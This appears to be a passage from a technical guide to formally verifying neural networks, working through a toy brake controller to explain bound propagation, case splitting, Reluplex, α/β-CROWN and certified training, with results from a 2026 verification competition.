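A valid file may still contain the wrong formula. In the cruise-control example of Demarchi and colleagues, the formula limits the acceleration to between −3 and 1, but their explanation gives the range as −1 to 3. A network that suggests an acceleration of 2 would satisfy the explanation and violate the formula. The formula is probably the intended version, since a cruise control usually brakes harder than it accelerates, but a verifier would process either one because it cannot check the formula against what was intended.

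Errors also arise because requirements are stated in terms of metres and switch positions, while networks receive scaled numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap. Their example is a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. Treating the two values as separate cases makes verification much slower as the number of such inputs grows, so specification writers usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof for the whole range covers both real cases, but a counterexample at 0.97 may not show a real fault, because the device will never produce that value.

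Forgetting the scale can have worse effects. Suppose an engineer wants a rule for closing speeds above 50 kilometres per hour and adds `(assert (>= X_0 50.0))` to the toy controller's file, which already requires X_0 to be at most 1. No number satisfies both assertions, so the answer is unsat for any network. The property is vacuous, meaning it holds only because there are no inputs for which it could fail. The verifier's answer is still correct under the definition of Roy and colleagues, since no input satisfies all the assertions. A quick check is to delete the assertion about the output and run the file again. If the answer is still unsat, the set of allowed inputs is empty. To catch contradictory output conditions as well, the engineer can run the full file on a network known to break the requirement and check that the answer is sat.

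Some properties cover many inputs but are still useless. "The braking command is never negative" is true of the toy controller, but also of any network whose output is a sum of ReLUs, whatever the weights inside them. "The command never exceeds 1.5" is a real restriction, but a controller that never brakes also satisfies it. An upper limit on braking should therefore be paired with a property that requires enough braking in dangerous situations, such as y ≥ 0.8 at high speeds and small gaps.

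### Conditions that nobody can write on pixels

Each input to the toy controller has its own meaning, unlike a single pixel in an image. To verify that a car brakes whenever its camera picture contains a pedestrian, an engineer would need a condition on the pixel values that is true of exactly those pictures. Nobody can write such a condition for pedestrians, cats or stop signs. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) notes that there is no established mathematical method for describing the range of images a system may encounter. Engineers therefore verify other properties as substitutes.

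The most common substitute is local robustness around photographs of pedestrians, which covers only pedestrians whose images match one of those photographs almost pixel for pixel. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that small pixel noise also fails to capture changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway.

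Another approach is to vary the position of the camera. For MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, researchers scanned indoor scenes as dense clouds of points, from which a program can calculate the picture a camera would take from any position. The property file lists the lowest and highest value each pixel reaches while the camera moves or turns slightly. These ranges include every picture along the movement, but also many that no camera could take, because each pixel can vary independently. The movements are tiny, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. The method also needs a scan of the scene, and it leaves out anything that was not there at the time, such as a person who walks in later.

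Xie and colleagues stay closer to the original requirement by letting a second network stand in for the missing condition. If g is a network trained to detect stop signs and f is the driving network, the property is

for every image x: g(x) = "yes" implies f(x) = "decelerate".

The proof does not cover any sign that g misses. If both networks were trained on the same pictures, they may well miss the same signs, so Xie and colleagues recommend different training data for g and preferably a different design. They also suggest that regulators could supply such networks as a reference. False detections by g are less dangerous but can prevent a proof, because g may output "yes" for meaningless pixel patterns that do not require the car to slow down.

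A generative model, a network that produces images, avoids most such patterns by restricting the property to pictures that it can make. Katz and colleagues applied this to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images of 8 by 16 pixels. Their generator G takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, which together form the state s. It also takes two further numbers, z, which stand for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. Connecting the generator to the controller f gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, and the property becomes

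for every s ∈ S and z ∈ Z: f(G(s, z)) ∈ Y.

Katz and colleagues used properties of this form and equations for the aircraft's motion to prove that if an aircraft starts on the runway, pointing within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. It was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues rejected one candidate generator that produced only views between the dashes of the centre line. The generator they kept often made faulty images when z was near the ends of its range from −1 to 1, so they cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8. They found this fault while studying their first verification results, so they narrowed the property after seeing those results. They checked that the generator still came about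 as close to the training pictures as before, but that check cannot detect missing weather or times of day if the training pictures lack them too.

A generator can also add variation that does not matter for control. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that the extra numbers z added noise to irrelevant parts of the background. The computed set of states that the system might reach was between 2 and 637 times as large as with a model that makes exactly one image for each state. Proofs are much easier with one image per state, but the property then leaves out the variation of a real sensor. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, keep some variation but tie it to physical quantities. Their model reproduced unseen camera frames more faithfully than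 generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. They also settled more than 80 per cent of the possible states on a colour-image version of an emergency-braking problem, which had no previously reported verification results.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that such a guarantee is limited by the quality of the generative model in the property, and adds that a failed proof may point to a part of the input range where the generator needs more training. A successful proof does not reveal gaps in the generator's training. If the training data includes no pedestrians in dark clothing at night, the generator is unlikely to produce one, and the proof can succeed for every state without checking whether the system brakes for such an image.

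## Proving a property with bounds and case splits

The toy brake controller is small enough to show every step of a proof. With the closing speed x₁ and the gap x₂ both between 0 and 1, it computes

z₁ = x₁ − x₂

z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

Suppose an engineer wants to check whether the braking command y always stays at or below each of three limits, 1.5, 1.2, and 0.9. The true maximum of y is 1, so the limits 1.5 and 1.2 hold and 0.9 does not. A verifier has to determine this without being given the maximum.

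### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. The sum z₁ ranges from −1, when the speed is 0 and the gap is 1, to 1, when the speed is 1 and the gap is 0. The sum z₂ has the same range. A ReLU turns each range into 0 to 1, so adding the two outputs gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 2.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, upper and lower limits on a network's values that hold for every allowed input. The simplest form is interval bound propagation. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it does the reverse.

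An upper bound of 2 neither proves nor refutes "y is at most 1.5". The command could reach 2 only if both ReLUs output 1, but z₁ reaches 1 only when the gap is 0, and z₂ only when the gap is 1. Intervals don't track how values that depend on the same input are related, and the bounds get looser with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead of more precise bounds in parts of some test networks, the final bounds changed by 2.5 to 5.6 in four-layer networks and by at least 750 in a six-layer network.

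### Straight lines in place of ReLUs

To prove the limit of 1.5, the verifier must keep x₂ in the calculation until it cancels. The bend in the ReLU prevents this, so the verifier replaces each ReLU with one straight line that never runs below it and another that never runs above it.

Suppose z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always gives 0. Such a neuron is stable and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its graph then runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and rises to (u, u). The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope u/(u − l) and stays on or above the graph. For the lower line, any slope α from 0 to 1 works, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Together,

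αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is 0.5(z + 1). Putting it in place of both ReLUs gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 0.5.

The gap has cancelled. Since x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 1.5, which proves the property.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces the last layer of ReLUs with lines, substitutes the weighted sums that feed them, and repeats until only the inputs remain. To find an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line for each ReLU with a positive coefficient and the lower line for each ReLU with a negative one. The result is a linear function of the inputs. Its maximum over a box is at a corner, which the verifier finds from the signs of the coefficients.

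Every line needs values for l and u. The verifier can get them by running the same backward calculation with the hidden neuron treated as the output. Tighter values make some neurons stable and bring the lines of the others closer to the ReLU. At z = 0, for example, the upper line is 0.5 too high for the range −1 to 1, but only 0.05 too high for −0.1 to 0.1. To save time, the program in LeCates and Wu (2026), *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, computes intervals first and repeats the backward calculation only where the intervals leave neurons unstable.

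### Splitting into cases

The same lines cannot prove that y is at most 1.2. At speed 1 and gap 0.5, z₁ and z₂ both equal 0.5. Each upper line allows 0.75 there, for a total of 1.5, although the true command is 1.

Branch and bound gets further by splitting an undecided problem into cases and bounding each until all are proved or a counterexample appears. The natural cases for a ReLU are "off" (z ≤ 0, output 0) and "on" (z ≥ 0, output z), because in either case it is exactly linear. For the toy controller the search runs as follows:

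- ReLU 1 off: y = ReLU(z₂), which is at most 1.
- ReLU 1 on: the upper line for ReLU 2 gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which can still reach 1.5, so the verifier splits this case again.
- ReLU 1 on, ReLU 2 off: y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- Both on: y = 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1.

The three final cases cover the whole square, and y is at most 1 in each, so y never exceeds 1.2. The same search disproves the limit of 0.9. With ReLU 1 on and ReLU 2 off, y is exactly x₁ − x₂, which reaches 1 at (1, 0). That input satisfies the conditions of the case, so it is a counterexample.

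A verifier can also split the range of an input. Halving the range of x₁ and then halving the upper half gives speeds from 0 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. The sums z₁ and z₂ have narrower ranges in each box, and the new upper lines limit y to 0.67, 0.9 and 1.2, which again proves the property. Splitting x₂ first would have been a poor choice because x₂ does not appear in the bound x₁ + 0.5. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for avoiding such splits. For each input, the verifier multiplies the size of its coefficient in the linear bound by the width of its range, then splits the input with the largest product.

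The choice of which ReLU to split matters just as much. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared two rules for making this choice on a small image network. The first picks the split with the largest estimated improvement in the bound. The second computes bounds for a few of the best candidates before choosing. Despite the extra computation, the second rule cut the average time per property from 226 to 118 seconds.

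### How many cases there can be

Each ReLU can be on or off, so n ReLUs have 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method that could always decide in reasonable time whether a counterexample exists would also make it possible to solve all those problems in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

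The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the variables are true or false, and the solver must satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r))

equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can add up these values for all n clauses, and the sum reaches n only when the inputs solve the puzzle. A counterexample to "the sum stays below n" is therefore a solution. To keep each input at 0 or 1, two more ReLUs can compute |p − ½|, which the property then requires to equal ½.

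NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and most patterns never occur. The lines z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 0 are the diagonals of the toy controller's square and cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern. 300 straight lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 regions, so a network with two inputs and a single layer of 300 ReLUs has at most that many patterns. With five inputs, the limit is about 20 billion. More layers allow more patterns, but bounds rule out many of them at once. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds fixed all the others.

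### Reluplex and learning from dead ends

Satisfiability solvers are general programs that look for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. The obvious way to encode a network is to write each ReLU as an either-or statement, but Albarghouthi explains that the solver may then work through every combination of cases. Reluplex avoids this by splitting ReLUs into cases as late as it can. Its name combines ReLU and simplex, a standard method for solving linear constraints.

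Reluplex treats the input zᵢ and the output rᵢ of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. A search for a counterexample to "y is at most 0.9" could go like this:

1. It starts with x₁ = x₂ = 0, which makes z₁ = 0, z₂ = −1 and y = 0. A counterexample needs y above 0.9.
2. It raises y to 0.95. Since y = r₁ + r₂, it raises r₁ to 0.95 as well.
3. Now r₁ is 0.95 but z₁ is 0, which violates the ReLU. To repair this, it raises z₁ to 0.95 by raising x₁ to 0.95.
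4. The sum z₂ becomes −0.05, which agrees with r₂ = 0. Every condition holds, and (0.95, 0) is a counterexample.

The search needed no split. Reluplex, the implementation by Katz and colleagues, splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. They compared it with other solvers on eight simple questions about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and none of the four general satisfiability solvers answered more than two.

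Solvers in this tradition also learn from failed cases. Suppose the engineer requires y ≥ 0.5 whenever the closing speed is at least 0.8. Both ReLUs can be off only if x₁ is at most 0.5, so that combination is impossible here. A solver that finds this records the rule "not both off" and never tries the combination again. In a large network, such a rule may involve a few ReLUs out of hundreds, and each use can remove a whole branch of the search. NeuralSAT builds its search around such rules.

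Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, carry the rules over from one question to the next. A combination that is impossible for speeds above 0.8 is also impossible for speeds above 0.9, because the new set of allowed inputs lies within the old one. Engineers often ask such series of questions, for instance to find the largest ε at which a decision is still robust. Adding the technique to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, made verifying these series up to 1.9 times as fast.

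### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program asks for the maximum of a linear function under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU this way, an engineer adds a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·s, r ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The constraints force r to equal 0 when s = 0 and z when s = 1. An optimiser such as Gurobi can then maximise y over the whole network. For the toy controller it would return exactly 1, which is enough to answer all three of the engineer's questions.

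The optimiser also works by branch and bound, splitting on the switches. To bound a case, it lets the undecided switches take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating s from the constraints then gives r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as before. Loose bounds l and u therefore make this method less effective too.

Mixed-integer programming works best on small networks, and verifiers now combine it with faster bounding methods. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN says it used mixed-integer programming on ordinary processors to find the tightest possible l and u for as many neurons as time allowed. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier's 2026 version still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

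### Zonotopes and star sets

Another family of methods pushes a whole set of inputs through the network and looks at the set that comes out. The methods differ in the shapes they use. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The toy controller's square becomes

x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5a, x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5b,

which gives z₁ = 0.5a − 0.5b and z₂ = 0.5a + 0.5b. Because both sums use the same a and b, their connection survives. At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope needs a band with parallel sides, here from 0.5z to 0.5z + 0.5, and a new coefficient for the position within the band. With c and d as the new coefficients,

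y = 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.25c + 0.25d.

The output therefore lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The upper limit matches the one from separate lines, but the lower limit is looser than the 0 that intervals gave.

A star set also has a centre and directions, but its coefficients must satisfy a list of linear constraints instead of varying independently. A star set can describe a triangle, which a zonotope cannot, so it can follow each of the toy controller's four triangles exactly. To stay exact, the verifier must split a set whenever a ReLU is unstable, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier built on star sets, with versions for images, videos and graphs. It also offers an approximate mode because of this growth. The verifier nnenum switches between fast zonotopes and more precise star sets as the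 problem requires.

### CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN

The backward calculation with straight lines is known as CROWN, and an equivalent method goes by the name DeepPoly. It leaves open which slope α each lower line should have. For the requirement that y is at least 0.5 when the speed is at least 0.8, z₁ and z₂ both range from −0.2 to 1. With the same slope α for both ReLUs,

y ≥ α(x₁ − x₂) + α(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = α(2x₁ − 1) ≥ 0.6α.

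A slope of 0 gives a bound of 0, which is useless here, while a slope of 1 gives 0.6 and proves the requirement. Over the whole square, where x₁ can be 0, a slope of 1 gives only −1 and a slope of 0 gives 0, so no fixed slope is best everywhere.

CROWN sets the slopes by a rule of thumb. α-CROWN, used for branch and bound in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), adjusts them by gradient ascent, taking small steps in whichever direction improves the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes used to compute the hidden neurons' l and u, which moves the upper lines closer to the ReLUs. It can therefore find a better bound than a linear-programming solver (one that optimises a linear function under linear constraints), which finds the best bound for fixed l and u.

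A verifier that combines these bounds with ReLU splits can get stuck on a case that contains no inputs. Suppose it had kept α = 0 for the requirement above and had split both ReLUs. In the case where both are off, y is 0, which seems to break the requirement. No input in the box turns both off, but plain CROWN computes its bound over the whole box without using the conditions z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0. No ReLU is left to split, so the verifier cannot rule the case out. Xu and colleagues showed that such a search is incomplete, and they used a linear-programming solver to detect empty cases.

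β-CROWN makes that solver unnecessary by putting the conditions into the bound. Since z₁ and z₂ are not positive in this case, adding a non-negative multiple β of each can only lower the expression:

y ≥ 0 + β(x₁ − x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) = β(2x₁ − 1) ≥ 0.6β.

With β = 1 the bound is 0.6, which is enough. Larger values of β raise the bound without limit, which is possible only because no input falls in this case. In practice each split has its own β, and the verifier adjusts all of them together with the slopes α. Wang and colleagues proved that for fixed l and u, the best α and β give the same bound as a linear-programming solver, and that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete.

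Even the best lines bound each ReLU separately. A cutting plane is an extra inequality that links several ReLUs. For the toy controller, r₁ + r₂ ≤ x₁ is true in all four triangles, and it proves y ≤ 1 without any split. α,β-CROWN generates such inequalities automatically, some from combinations the search has already ruled out.

Wang and colleagues measured how much these steps add on a network with five layers of 100 ReLUs that reads handwritten digits. Plain CROWN reached a certified accuracy of 16 per cent, meaning that for 16 per cent of the 1,000 test images, the network gave the correct label and CROWN proved it locally robust. The best method that relaxed several ReLUs jointly reached 51 per cent. β-CROWN with case splits, helped by mixed-integer programming for some of the hidden bounds, reached 69.9 per cent. No verifier could have exceeded 84.2 per cent, because the network misclassified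 the remaining images or an attack found counterexamples for them. β-CROWN took about 102 seconds per image, compared with 0.7 for plain CROWN.

### Graphics processors and the search for counterexamples

A linear-programming solver takes many steps, each of which depends on the one before, while a CROWN calculation consists mainly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors are built to do. A verifier using CROWN can so stack thousands of cases and bound them together. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of input boxes at once.

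This makes it more efficient to compute loose bounds on many cases than tight bounds on a few. For one image network, Wang and colleagues list results for an older verifier that bounded each case with a linear-programming solver. It examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and left 36 per cent of the properties undecided after an hour. β-CROWN examined about 208,000 cases but took 118 seconds and left 3 per cent undecided. Part of the difference may come from hardware, since the older figures come from an earlier publication. On another digit network, semidefinite programming, a slower method with potentially tighter bounds, needed more than 20 hours per image and certified 43.4 per cent of the images, whereas β-CROWN needed 21 seconds and certified 70.5 per cent.

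Bounds and case splits cannot prove a false property, so α,β-CROWN usually looks for a counterexample first. It starts from many points in the allowed set and moves each in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If a point leaves the set, the program moves it back to the edge. For the limit of 0.9 on the toy controller, a search from (0.6, 0.3) raises the speed and lowers the gap until it reaches the counterexample (1, 0). A search from (0.2, 0.5) stays where it started, because both ReLUs are off there and small changes do not affect the output. Because searches can get stuck this way, the verifier uses many starting points, and a failed search does not prove that the property holds.

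If the search finds no counterexample, the verifier computes bounds without splitting. It begins branch and bound only if these bounds are inconclusive, and it starts from them. It keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller cases, where they may be easier to find.

### What makes a network hard to verify

The number of ReLUs is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, because only the unstable ones need approximation or splitting. For speeds of at least 0.9 and gaps of at most 0.1, the toy controller's z₁ lies between 0.8 and 1, so ReLU 1 is stable and only ReLU 2 needs this treatment. Widening the set of allowed inputs makes more neurons unstable and loosens the bounding lines for those already unstable. The same network can therefore be easy to verify for a small ε and impractical to verify for a larger one.

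The number of inputs determines which kind of split is practical. Halving every range once turns a problem with five inputs into 32 boxes. For the road-sign images, which have 12,288 inputs, it would produce 2 to the power 12,288 boxes. Xu and colleagues note that input splitting does not scale even to the 3,072 inputs of the small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. Verifiers therefore usually split inputs for controllers and ReLUs for image networks.

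The shape of the allowed set also affects how hard a property is to prove. If an attacker may change any five pixels of a 28 by 28 image by any amount, there are about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels to consider. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) groups these sets, computes one bound for each group and divides only the groups that remain undecided. It uses a mixed-integer program to settle any single set of five pixels that is still undecided. On fully connected networks, this method proved robustness for 87.2 per cent of the candidate cases, compared with 42.5 per cent for the best earlier method.

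Attention layers, the main component of transformers, are harder to bound than ReLU layers because they multiply numbers that both depend on the input, and they use exponentials and division. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, the standard linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 when both numbers are 0, although the true product is 0. Splitting a ReLU removes its approximation error, but halving both ranges of a product only cuts the largest error to a quarter, so some error remains however many times the verifier splits. α,β-CROWN accepts transformers and can split on these operations, but the guarantee that a finite number of splits leaves no approximation applies only to ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions.

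Verifying a wide network can exhaust the graphics processor's memory before it reaches the time limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They tried two ways of sharing the load between two processors. Dividing the calculation halved peak memory, but required their program to use intervals inside the divided parts, which caused the loose bounds in deep networks mentioned above. Dividing only the stored weights, and reassembling each layer when it was needed, gave exactly the same bounds as one processor and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. They also used this second method to complete a proof for a large network that sorts images into 100 classes. However, during branch and bound the slopes α took up more memory than the weights, so reducing the memory used for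 weights will not be enough for much larger networks.

### Guarantees that hold with a probability

When a proof is out of reach, sampling can provide a weaker guarantee. The verifier of Tumlin and colleagues has a mode based on conformal inference, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the network or the shape of the distribution. In the simplest form of the method, the engineer draws m inputs at random and records the highest output. If the next input comes from the same source, its output is equally likely to hold any rank among the m + 1 outputs, so the chance that it exceeds the recorded maximum is at most 1/(m + 1).

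The computing time for conformal inference depends on how quickly the network runs, not on how many of its neurons are unstable. Tumlin and colleagues use it for large networks that segment lung X-rays, where exact methods are impractical. Unlike RoMA, a method for black-box networks, it does not require the scores to follow a normal distribution.

The toy controller shows why such a guarantee falls far short of a proof. The claim "y is at most 0.99" is false, but only about 0.5 per cent of the square violates it, so a hundred random inputs would all satisfy it about six times in ten. The engineer could then correctly state that the next random input has at most about a 1 per cent chance of producing an output above the highest so far, but an attacker could deliberately choose (1, 0), which violates the claim. Like any guarantee based on sampling, this one also fails to apply if the inputs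 in use come from a different distribution than the samples.

### What to try first

For a control network with a handful of physical inputs and a few hundred ReLUs, an engineer can sensibly start by searching for counterexamples, then compute α-CROWN bounds, and then split the input region into boxes. Any boxes still undecided can go to a mixed-integer program or an exact star-set method, both practical at this size. If the property will later include the equations of the vehicle or the patient, a tool that also handles products and sines is worth choosing from the outset.

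For an image network, the search for counterexamples should come first again, since it quickly removes the images for which the property is false. α-CROWN can then prove the easy cases, and β-CROWN with ReLU splitting can try the rest under a short time limit. On the three image networks that Wang and colleagues used to test complete verification, β-CROWN settled more than 90 per cent of the properties within 10 seconds, but a few were still undecided after an hour. If many images remain undecided, a longer time limit will probably help little, because each further level of splits can double the number of cases. The engineer can instead accept a smaller ε, which weakens the property, or retrain the network so that fewer neurons are unstable.

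## Training a network so that it can be verified

An engineer whose proof attempt stays undecided can change the network instead of the verifier. The weights determine how loose a verifier's bounds are, and two networks can compute exactly the same function with very different bounds. For x between −1 and 1, suppose that one network computes ReLU(x) and another computes

ReLU(10x) − ReLU(9x),

which equals ReLU(x) for every x. Interval bounds place the first output between 0 and 1, which is exact, and the second between −9 and 10. Even the best straight lines around each ReLU allow the second output to reach 5.

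Training for accuracy does not favor networks that are easy to verify, because it only compares outputs with correct answers. It can produce large weights that cancel each other out, and the errors in interval bounds then accumulate from layer to layer, as *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) describes.

In adversarial training, a program searches near each training image for a version that the network handles badly, then trains the network on that version. This makes the network hard to fool, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that verifiers still cannot prove its robustness in a reasonable time. The search tries individual points, so training on what it finds does little to tighten the verifier's bounds over the whole ball of inputs around each image.

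The gap between robustness to tested attacks and certified robustness is wide on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) cites a network that withstood attacks of radius 4/255 on 57.70 per cent of images. The best earlier certified accuracy was 9.54 per cent, on downscaled images and at a smaller radius of 1/255. A radius of 1/255 lets each colour value change by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

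### A loss with two parts

A training program measures a network's error with a number, the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Certified training adds a verifier's bounds to that number. In MTL-IBP, one of the methods that De Palma and colleagues tested, the program does the following for each training image:

1. It attacks the image, looking within the allowed ball for a version on which the network does badly.
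2. It uses interval bounds to compute the smallest lead that the correct label could have over each other label anywhere in the ball.
3. It turns both results into errors and mixes them:

loss = (1 − a) × (error on the attacked image) + a × (error on the interval bounds).

Setting a to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives training on intervals alone. The true worst-case error is at least the error found by the attack, which may miss the worst image in the ball, and at most the error computed from intervals, which are conservative.

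With only two labels and a lead of m for the correct one, the usual error is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the attack still leaves the correct label a lead of 2, but the intervals allow the lead to fall to −4. The error is 0.13 for the attacked image and 4.02 for the intervals. With a = 0.5, the loss is 2.07, nearly all of it from the intervals, so training mainly tightens the bounds. With a = 0.004, the loss is 0.14, most of it from the attacked image.

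Interval bounds give better results here than tighter bounds, even though tighter bounds would seem the obvious choice. De Palma attributes this to the relative smoothness and continuity of interval bounds, which suit a procedure that improves the weights in small steps. Computing them also takes only roughly two to four times as much computation as running the network. They can still overwhelm training at the start, so the program begins with small weights and a radius of zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of De Palma and colleagues, the radius then grew to its full size over 80 passes through the training images.

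The proof comes from a sound verifier run after training, not from a low training loss, so designers can use a loss that is not a valid bound. SABR, a competing method, computes intervals only for a small box around the attacked image. That box may not contain the worst image in the ball, but missing it cannot produce a false proof.

### How much weight to give the bounds

Raising *a* generally makes a network easier to prove robust but less accurate. The toy brake controller shows how accuracy can suffer. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 on its braking command, twice the true maximum. A simpler network, y = ReLU(x₁), does not use the gap, and its interval bound of 1 is exact. But at a closing speed of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5, it gives a command of 0.5, while the original does not brake. A heavy penalty on loose bounds can push training towards networks that, like this one, discard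 useful information.

De Palma and colleagues tested different values of a, the weight on the bounds, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. At radius 8/255, raising a from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy from 57.15 to 53.35 per cent and raised certified accuracy from 33.84 to 35.44 per cent. More weight on the bounds does not always raise certified accuracy, because an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly. At radius 2/255, MTL-IBP with a = 0.004 reached 80.11 per cent accuracy and 63.24 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 68.06 and 56.18 per cent for an earlier network trained on intervals alone.

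The best a also depends on the verifier used. For the 2/255 network, branch and bound proved the 63.24 per cent, bounds that needed less computation and no case splits proved 51.35 per cent, and interval bounds alone proved nothing. For the 8/255 network with a = 0.5, interval bounds alone proved 34.64 per cent, and branch and bound added less than one percentage point. Case splitting is less effective at large radii, so verification there depends more on how the network was trained.

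These scores are probably slightly too high, because De Palma and colleagues chose their settings on the same images they used for the final evaluation, as is common in the field. A single pair of scores also shows only one of the compromises a method can reach between accuracy and certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore searched automatically for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither measure can rise without the other falling. They found that many published networks were poorly tuned and that recent progress looked smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at large radii. SABR was generally better where accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where guarantees were stronger. An engineer should therefore decide how much accuracy the application can give up before choosing a method.

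### Six networks and the cost of checking them

Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers, trained with MTL-IBP, that were used for problems in the 2026 competition. Four classify CIFAR-10 images, and two classify images from TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each perturbation radius, there is a standard seven-layer network and a version with more neurons per layer. The verifier α,β-CROWN tried to prove local robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

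| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

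Ordinary networks have long exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so even the best of these is about ten points less accurate. At 8/255 the standard network misclassifies more than four in ten unperturbed images. A carmaker could not use a network with that error rate to recognise obstacles, even if it had been verified.

The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties undecided. At 1,000 seconds each, these took about 832 hours, almost five weeks of computing. The 658 undecided images of the standard 2/255 network account for 183 of those hours. By comparison, De Palma and colleagues trained a similar network in about five hours on one graphics processor.

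Widening the network raised accuracy in all three cases, but it raised certified accuracy only on TinyImageNet, by about half a point. On CIFAR-10 it lowered certified accuracy by 5.76 points at 2/255 and by 0.89 points at 8/255. These drops do not show that the wide networks are less robust, because a verifier can leave true properties undecided. If every undecided property at 2/255 were true, the wide network would reach 74.61 per cent and the standard one 72.62 per cent. The wide network may well be the more robust of the two, but a safety case can count only the properties that have been proved.

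### One recipe, ten networks

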